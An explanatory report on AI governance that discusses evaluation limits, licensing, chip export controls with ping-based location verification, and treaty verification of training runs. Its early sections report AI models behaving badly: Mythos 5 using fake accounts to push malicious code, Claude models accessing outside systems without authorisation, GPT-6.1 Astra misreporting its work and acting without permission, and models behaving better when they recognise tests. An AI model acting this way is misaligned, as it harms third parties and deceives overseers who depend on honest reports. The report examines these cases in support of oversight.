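A test is saturated when a model gets nearly everything right, so the test no longer shows how much more the model could do. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The ExploitBench score shows that the model can exploit the flaws it was tested on, but doesn't show the limit of its hacking ability.

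Evaluators have responded with harder and more open-ended tests. METR (2026), a progress report published in June, lists eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. It also describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and reports that agents can complete such tasks that would take people weeks. These tests will stay useful longer than a set of questions, but they take more effort to build and grade. Saturation complicates licensing because a developer that can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability has to argue that the model will not use it or that safeguards will stop it, and both are harder to test.

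### When tests misjudge behaviour

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. This possibility became part of a dispute over the British tests of Mythos 5. In one run, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and the UK institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better, but they disagreed about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware that they were being evaluated. Better training would be a reason to grant a licence, but if the models behaved well because they recognised the tests, the good results would be nearly worthless. The scores alone do not show which explanation is right.

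Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. Only the other 10% are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the bound on the failure rate in the earlier calculation rises from 3/n to 30/n. Getting the bound down to one in a million then takes 30 million clean runs instead of three million. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs gives a bound. Testers rarely know what share of tests a model recognises, so they cannot simply correct for it.

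Behaviour can also change when a model gets new tools. The UK institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and without it the model could not have contacted an outside developer. The institute's hacking tests no longer include internet access by default. This protects bystanders but makes the tests less realistic, because customers routinely connect models to the internet. An office that licensed a model based on offline tests would know little about how the model behaves online.

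Testers may even be wrong about the conditions of their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. It is hard to draw conclusions about a model that attacks a real company while believing the company is part of an exercise.

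Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. It had overlooked another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and found the fourth only in August, while collecting files to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A licensing office would therefore have to check how a developer ran its tests as well as the scores it reported.

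### A cancelled release and a cautious review

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in September because of its own alignment tests, which measure how closely a model acts as people intend. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026) in an interview for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks unaided, so cancelling it meant giving up a product with commercial appeal. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

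Comparing the model with its predecessor was enough to show a problem and give OpenAI a good reason to stop, even though the tests did not measure the absolute risk of harm. A regulator could already use a similar rule and refuse any model that does clearly worse on honesty or obedience than the one it replaces. The case is much less informative about models that pass, because the deception OpenAI's tests caught was visible, and nobody knows how many subtler cases they would miss.

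Passing an evaluation can also become less meaningful over time. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them. If a developer responds to a failed test by training the model until it passes, the next result is weaker evidence than the first.

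The decision was also entirely OpenAI's, and another company with the same results could have gone ahead. A licence that applied only at release would have left OpenAI free to use the model internally. Jain told reporters that development should be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or with users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, which seems wise because models have broken out of test environments before release.

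METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment shows how difficult it is to conclude that a model is safe enough. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

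METR could not rule out that the models were misaligned, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for doing so confidently. It was also not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

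A licence based on this reasoning would not last long. The argument that a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited weakens with each more capable model and has to be made again from the start. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows the same pattern. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

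### Licensing with imperfect tests

Regulators can therefore use present tests to justify refusing a release, but not to certify that a model is safe. Cotra thinks talk of auditing and verification is premature given the state of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could check. Official approval based on such evidence might give the public more confidence than the evidence warrants.

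But regulators in other fields also approve products without perfect tests. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, the trial shows only that the side effect occurs in fewer than about one patient in 1,000, and millions of people may then take the drug. Regulators approve it anyway if the benefits seem worth the risk, keep collecting reports of harm and withdraw it if necessary. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could fly the three billion test hours needed to demonstrate this, so engineers combine tests of individual parts with backup systems and calculations of how failures could spread. On this view, an office that waited for proof of safety would never license anything, and the FRONTIER Act follows the usual approach by comparing benefits and risks.

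The comparison with drugs and aircraft is persuasive up to a point. An AI model may behave differently because it is being tested, whereas a patient's liver does not. Aircraft engineers also understand why a wing holds and can calculate what happens when a part fails, but nobody can yet do the same for a large AI model. The practice of approving something provisionally and continuing to monitor it does carry over. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can start with a few customers, monitor what happens and switch the model off, much as OpenAI started GPT-6 Astra with a limited group. A provisional licence makes sense in that case, but much less sense for a model whose weights the developer intends to publish, since publication is irreversible.

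### What outsiders can check in the meantime

Developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In October 2025, Anthropic published an early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. An internal review and a review by METR came out alongside the report.

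Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent harm from known problems. It acknowledges that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may be aware of tests more often, than the company believes.

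Splitting the argument up like this lets a reviewer challenge one claim at a time, which a bare list of test scores does not. But a well-organised argument can still be unconvincing. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was very low.

A reviewer who works inside the company can look for evidence that the company did not think to provide. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff about the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk, according to Akinai Kanehiro (2026) in the Japanese *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The agreements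 allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

An assessor's access to evidence does not guarantee that the public will see it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and describe which conclusions depended on them. Readers still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, as they would a company's report on itself. A public office with a legal right to the unredacted material, as the FRONTIER Act would provide, could check both the company's claims and the assessor's.

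Resident assessors also depend on the company's continued agreement unless a law requires their access. However, they can follow changes in training, monitoring and internal use, unlike a licensing office that examines each model just before release. METR's June progress report found periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than testing a single model at its release.

The November 2026 Carnegie report on California's SB 53 starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may lock in ineffective rules, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues therefore want the law to produce evidence as well as impose obligations. They urge California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Incident reports could correct some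 of the errors of pre-release testing because they record what models did in use, but they arrive only after something has gone wrong, and only if someone noticed. Anthropic's overlooked fourth incident took place in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August.

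## Chip export controls and the verification of chip location

Export controls apply much earlier than a licence would, because they limit who can get the chips needed to train an advanced model. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Shipping such a chip directly to China without permission clearly breaks the rule, but a company may lawfully sell one to a buyer in Malaysia, and it may turn up in China six months later. The regulator, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has no routine way to learn that the chip has moved.

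Ansari notes that the controls depend on several abilities they do not provide. Officials would have to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from getting the same computing power through the cloud or by combining weaker chips.

The way companies sell chips makes this harder. American firms design most of the AI chips sold abroad but have them made outside the United States, so American police get few chances to intercept them. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing records, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and inspections abroad.

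### How many chips reach China

Smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET and Tavenner, 2026). Together, those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The interview gives no source for the figure, but it mentions statistical models of the total built by researchers at Epoch AI and the think tank CNAS.

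These models build on more than ten smuggling schemes known from indictments and press reports. Those schemes give a minimum, and the modellers have to guess how much smuggling went undetected. Suppose the known schemes had moved 60,000 chips. If half of all smuggling were hidden, the true total would be 120,000, but if 90% were hidden, it would be 600,000. The figure of 450,000 is therefore only a rough estimate.

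Few dispute that chips are being smuggled. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through purchases by universities and shipments via Southeast Asia. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled.

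### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Satellite positioning is a poor way to track these chips. GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and a smuggler can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative is ping-based location verification, which measures how quickly a chip answers a message:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
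2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
3. The server checks that the signature belongs to that chip and records how long the exchange took.
4. The server converts this time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The last step relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the chip's distance d from the server is at most

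d = v × t / 2.

The signal travels to the chip and back, so the chip's maximum distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed. Light travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. In optical fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The fibre limit is closer to how the internet works, but the vacuum limit holds for any equipment. A smuggler with a faster connection than fibre, such as a microwave link, could keep the chip more than 1,000 km away and still respond within 10 milliseconds.

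Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, which has a landmark server. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 1,900 km away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is not in Hainan or on the mainland. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, and about 25 through fibre. Forwarding the message through a computer in Malaysia would not help a smuggler, because the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

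The same reply does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, since Singapore, Bangkok and Jakarta are also within 1,500 km. More servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. The timing has to be much tighter near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need an answer in less than a millisecond to rule out China, including the time the chip takes to sign it.

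Extra delay can only make a chip seem farther away. Busy networks, indirect cable routes, slow equipment and smugglers can all lengthen the round trip, but none of them can shorten it. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server. If the reply in the example takes 40 milliseconds, however, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km, which includes Malaysia and nearly all of China. A slow reply also doesn't show that a chip was smuggled, because an honest customer with a bad connection would get the same result.

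This suits a rule that makes the owner show that a chip is in an allowed country, but it is much less useful to a prosecutor who has to prove that the chip is in a forbidden one. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Grunewald similarly claims only that officials can "rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer.

A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. It then stops responding to location checks, as would a broken chip or one in a data centre that is offline for security reasons. Officials can notice that a chip is missing only if they have a registry of every chip, its owner and its intended location. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended combining location verification with such a registry.

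The most serious technical weakness is the secret key. Someone who extracts it from a chip can put it into another computer near the landmark server, and that computer will answer the server on time while the real chip works in China. Like other physical attacks on chips, key extraction is a bigger worry with a state or a well-equipped criminal group than with an ordinary reseller. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

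### CSET's assessment

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026) compared this method with the alternatives. It judged each by whether regulators can verify the result and repeat the check, how accurate it is, and how well it resists cheating. The alternatives included physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and two other remote methods, GPS and working out a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

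Only ping-based verification and physical inspections met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. To compare the two that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and detection rates. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up on suspicious results, because a missed ping does not show what happened to the chip.

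CSET concluded that such a system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Brass and Aarne had been more optimistic, estimating that a purely software-based scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, according to IAPS, or about $2 for each chip in the 450,000 estimate. The low figure seems plausible for some servers and software, but staff to maintain a registry and inspectors to visit data centres would cost a lot more. The government should budget for both, because pings without follow-up would identify missing chips but lead to few convictions.

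CSET expects the system to help by producing leads for investigators and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. The report also warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings, including its limited precision. CSET puts accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to rule out that a chip is in China in most cases, but not to reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart or show whether a chip has moved from an approved company to an unapproved one across town.

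CSET advises BIS to let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria at first, so that the industry can develop and test solutions. BIS could then require the best ones or keep the choice open. CSET also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is elsewhere, even after several resales. Otherwise, each seller could say that the next owner was responsible for the chip. This body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers, so that chip companies would not be checking their own customers.

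### Chips that stay where they are

Chinese companies can rent chips through the cloud instead of smuggling them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes cloud access as a path of least resistance for buyers trying to avoid the controls. A chip in a Malaysian data centre can pass every location check while it trains a model for a customer in Beijing.

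In November 2026, BIS issued an interim rule that requires data centres abroad to get a licence before supplying companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, the unit used in the rule (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. The new rules also require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

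To enforce the rental limit, officials have to know who the customers are. Nvidia reportedly now demands customer lists from neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips and rent out their computing power) before it allocates chips to them. The neoclouds compile these lists themselves, and a Chinese firm could rent through a shell company registered elsewhere. Better location technology would not help officials identify the real customer.

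### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with "chip security mechanisms" and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Critics objected at once. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argued that tracking was not yet viable and could do more harm than good.

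The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a weaker version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic without legal training, quotes the new text and compares it with the old one.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
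| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if found appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within two years of the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and stronger ones might not be required until about the end of 2030, if ever. Commerce could act before these deadlines, and Rehman wants it to move much faster.

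The March text requires "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Exporters therefore don't face a duty that nobody can fulfil, as they might under a technology-forcing rule. The wording also seems to tie the first requirement to the technology available on the date of enactment. If a better method became usable six months later, Commerce might have to wait for the second, optional stage before requiring it.

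The text Rehman quotes does not specify how developed a technique must be to count as feasible. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that researchers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100 chips, and CSET considers the method feasible. But Ansari rates it only as near-term. A company could cite the remaining engineering work to argue that pings were not feasible on the date of enactment and that it should be allowed to use a simpler method.

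The Act also offers simpler options, such as on-site audits. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists inventory monitoring as another alternative to location tracking, although CSET found inventory tools too insecure. The audits only have to be "periodic", and Rehman objects that a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Still, audits are the only practical check on data centres without an internet connection. How well these options work depends largely on whether Commerce uses its discretion to require surprise visits and reject insecure tools.

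The March text also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a registry of where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Making the registry optional looks like a mistake, since officials need such a list to notice missing chips.

The Act would not stop a smuggled chip from working. According to the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, the bill's text states that it does not require kill switches or geofencing (which would disable a chip outside a permitted area). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

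In July 2026, supporters moved to add the Act and two other export-control bills to Congress's annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Support for the bills grew in November, after news of Huang's affair with a technology executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to include all three. Faisal reports that his approval was the last one needed and that negotiators could release the text within days.

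The Act was not yet law on 5 December, and the final wording may differ from the March version. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), one advocate gave as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

### Who says what is feasible

When lawmakers introduced the Act, they said the necessary technology existed. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

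Foster says that Nvidia took a different view in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Nvidia's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. As a co-sponsor, Foster has an interest in presenting the Act as workable.

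Nvidia's products partly support Foster's account. In December 2025, three months before the association's objection, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), the chief executive told senators that Fleet Intelligence helps detect smuggling but that no company can stop it alone.

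The association and Nvidia's engineers could both have been right, because a company can know how to make its own chips report their location even if the industry has never tested a compulsory system on determined smugglers. "Untested" was a fair description in March, but "potentially infeasible" is harder to defend, given what the association's best-known member was already offering. Nvidia decided to make the software compulsory after weeks of political pressure, and no known technical breakthrough explains the timing.

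Regulated firms know their products best, but they have reasons to slant what they say about them. A company that opposes a rule benefits from making it sound impossible, until the rule seems inevitable and the company benefits from presenting its own tool as sufficient. Nvidia may now have reached that second stage. Voltgrid News notes that no outsider has checked the figure of 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to customers who refuse. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not. Even if the 100,000 figure is right, the software covers fewer than a quarter as many chips as smugglers may have moved in two years.

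If the March wording survives, Commerce will have to decide what is feasible, and it should not rely on either kind of assurance. It could ask companies more specific questions, such as which chips can sign a reply, how quickly they can do it, and how often honest customers fail the check. An independent operator could then test the answers on a few thousand chips in several countries while a separate team tries to cheat. CSET's trial period could produce this evidence if the companies do not run the tests and report the results themselves.

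## A treaty limiting AI training and the verification of data centres

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but not what it is computing there. A treaty limiting AI training would require checking the computation itself. The party being checked would also be a state, which has far more ways to cheat than a chip reseller.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China agree not to carry out training runs above a set amount of computation without declaring them in advance and allowing monitoring. Both can keep developing AI, but each gets a warning before the other trains an unusually large model. A jointly run technical secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories and asks for access when something looks wrong. Daley assumes that both governments value this warning more than the chance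 to surprise each other. If the leading country expected its lead to be decisive and lasting, it would have little reason to sign, however good the monitoring was.

### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have started to discuss AI, but they are a long way from such a treaty. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

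Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). The public accounts do not mention inspections or a limit on training.

Even a signed promise of human control would be hard to check. Whether a person really made a decision depends on what happened inside a command post, such as how long an officer studied the software's recommendation and whether the officer could realistically refuse it. An officer who approves forty targets in ten minutes may leave the same log entries as one who examines each target carefully, and neither army is likely to let the other read its logs. A commander could also change a setting to remove the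 approval step during a war without outsiders noticing. Large training runs are easier to observe because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months and use a lot of electricity.

### What each side would have to verify

Suppose the treaty sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. With H100 chips at 40% utilisation, as in the earlier example, a run of that size would take about 32,500 chips for 90 days. The chips would draw about 23 megawatts, excluding cooling. Each government would then want to establish three things:

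- It knows of every cluster on the other side that is large enough for such a run.
- The declared clusters do only the work that their operators have declared. Checking this from outside is called workload verification.
- The checks do not expose its own models, methods or military work.

Unknown clusters are a serious problem because nobody has a complete list of existing chips. Smugglers may have moved 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which could equip about 14 clusters of the necessary size if all the chips were as fast as H100s. Chinese factories also make chips, and companies from both countries can rent computing elsewhere. Daley acknowledges that a real agreement would need help from other states that host chips and cloud services. Counting new chips as they leave the factory would be easier. Ansari notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities could make advanced chips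 (below 14 nanometres).

A large training run also may not need a single large cluster. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models. If it does, Ansari warns, large training runs could become less physically visible within a decade. The treaty would at least have to count work at several sites as one run, so inspectors at different sites would have to compare records.

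### Inspectors, satellites and electricity meters

Inspections are the most mature method. Ansari cites an assessment by Barnett and colleagues that found no technological obstacle to periodic inspections of data centres. Inspectors can count chips, record serial numbers, examine network connections and put seals on equipment that is supposed to stay off.

Surprise visits would not have to be very frequent to coincide with a long training run. If inspectors come to a site at random times, 12 times a year on average, the probability of at least one visit during a 90-day run is

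1 − e^(−12 × 90/365) ≈ 95%.

With four visits a year, it falls to about 63%. Covering 100 sites at the higher rate of 12 visits each would take 1,200 visits a year, which is a lot of work but conceivable for two large governments.

Inspectors who are in the building during a training run may still fail to recognise it, because an operator could switch the cluster to another job before they reach the machines. Visits are therefore much better for counting chips than for finding out how they have been used. Brundage and colleagues described a more demanding audit that would combine short-notice visits with hardware attestation, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to detect deception, but they did not yet consider it technically or organisationally feasible.

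Satellite and infrared images can help find large data centres, and a site's electricity use shows roughly how much computation it could have done. This sets an upper limit on the size of any hidden training run, but if the site legitimately serves millions of users, that limit may be far above the treaty threshold.

### Chips that keep their own records

An H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and network traffic. Engineers built these counters for debugging, and low-level software can access them. They might be good enough for monitoring a cooperative company, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary.

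One proposal for a more secure counter splits the counting among thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and disables part of the chip when the allowance runs out. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each is exposed on the surface of the chip. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against attacks that extract keys by measuring power use or disrupt the chip with sudden voltage changes.

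A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. It can also attest to which program it ran. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a training run stayed below the threshold without revealing the data or the model. The H100 has such an environment, but its protected mode doesn't yet work across several chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) is a summary by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, of a meeting it held in May with the Center for AI Safety. It reports that existing systems were typically impractical for training or running the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

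Trusted execution environments require trust in the company that designs the chip and manages its keys. An American customer may accept Nvidia's word, but the Chinese government has good reason not to, and the US government would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. Researchers have also repeatedly broken earlier versions, including Intel's SGX. The workshop summary concludes that attestations from trusted hardware are unlikely to be enough on their own against a state that controls the data centre.

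Another proposal would seal a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which would count the computation, record fingerprints of the training data and sign the results. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The designers recommend open-source components so that both sides can examine the logic.

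Petrie and colleagues, who proposed this design under the name FlexHEG, are confident that some version is feasible. But they expect early versions to compromise on security, and think strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has built one and tested it against physical attacks, or published how much it would slow the chip down.

### What treaties need and what is ready

Ansari's hardware survey covers 20 mechanisms: seven that monitor computing, six that verify claims about it and seven that enforce limits. It rates each for use in domestic regulation, a bilateral agreement, a treaty with its own verification body, and self-regulation by industry. Domestic regulators can do a lot with cloud records and customer checks. But a treaty body needs evidence that a government cannot easily fake, and most of the mechanisms that would provide it are among the least mature.

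| Method | What it could show the other side | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are at a site during the visit | Deployable |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is running, and roughly how hard | Deployable for coarse detection |
| On-chip counters | How much computation each chip has done | Needs research |
| Trusted execution environments | Which program ran, and facts about it | Needs research |
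| Guarantee processors | Amount of computation, data used, operations not performed | Needs research |
| Replayable training records | That a declared process produced a given model | Needs research |

Aarne and colleagues estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms. Another four years would then pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began in December 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

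That may be too late, because governments can demand special chips only while a few companies make all the advanced ones. Ansari estimates that this leverage could last until about 2036 but might erode by 2032. These dates are rough, and secret work at chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along than the published research. Still, a government that wants these mechanisms ready for a treaty in the early 2030s would have to start funding them now.

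Like the compute thresholds in current laws, a limit on training would not count computation used after training. In his companion survey of tools for governing models in use, Ansari illustrates this with an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10²⁴ FLOP in a model that computes for longer before each answer. A treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover the second model.

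The companion survey distinguishes between a model's developer, the company that runs it, its users, and people who modify it, because each can cheat in different ways. Many of the 20 tools work reasonably well when an honest company uses them to monitor its customers. Under a treaty, the company running the model may itself be the suspect and have its government's help. Ansari found no tool adequate against such a company.

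### Measuring a chip's electricity from outside

A sensor outside the chip avoids some of these problems because nobody has to trust the chip's maker or wait for a new design. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested whether the electric current a chip draws shows when it is training a model. It used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a power cable and measures changes in the current.

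Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running a finished model (inference) or training one. Idling and inference counted as permitted, and training as prohibited. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted recordings, and it flagged anything that differed from them. This is a sensible design for a treaty because inspectors don't need an example of every way to cheat.

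The system flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. By the calculation used earlier for clean test runs, the true miss rate for such episodes could still be up to about 1.6%.

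The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. For one chip this is a minor nuisance. If inspectors watched 100,000 chips separately and each produced false alarms at the same rate, they would get

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour.

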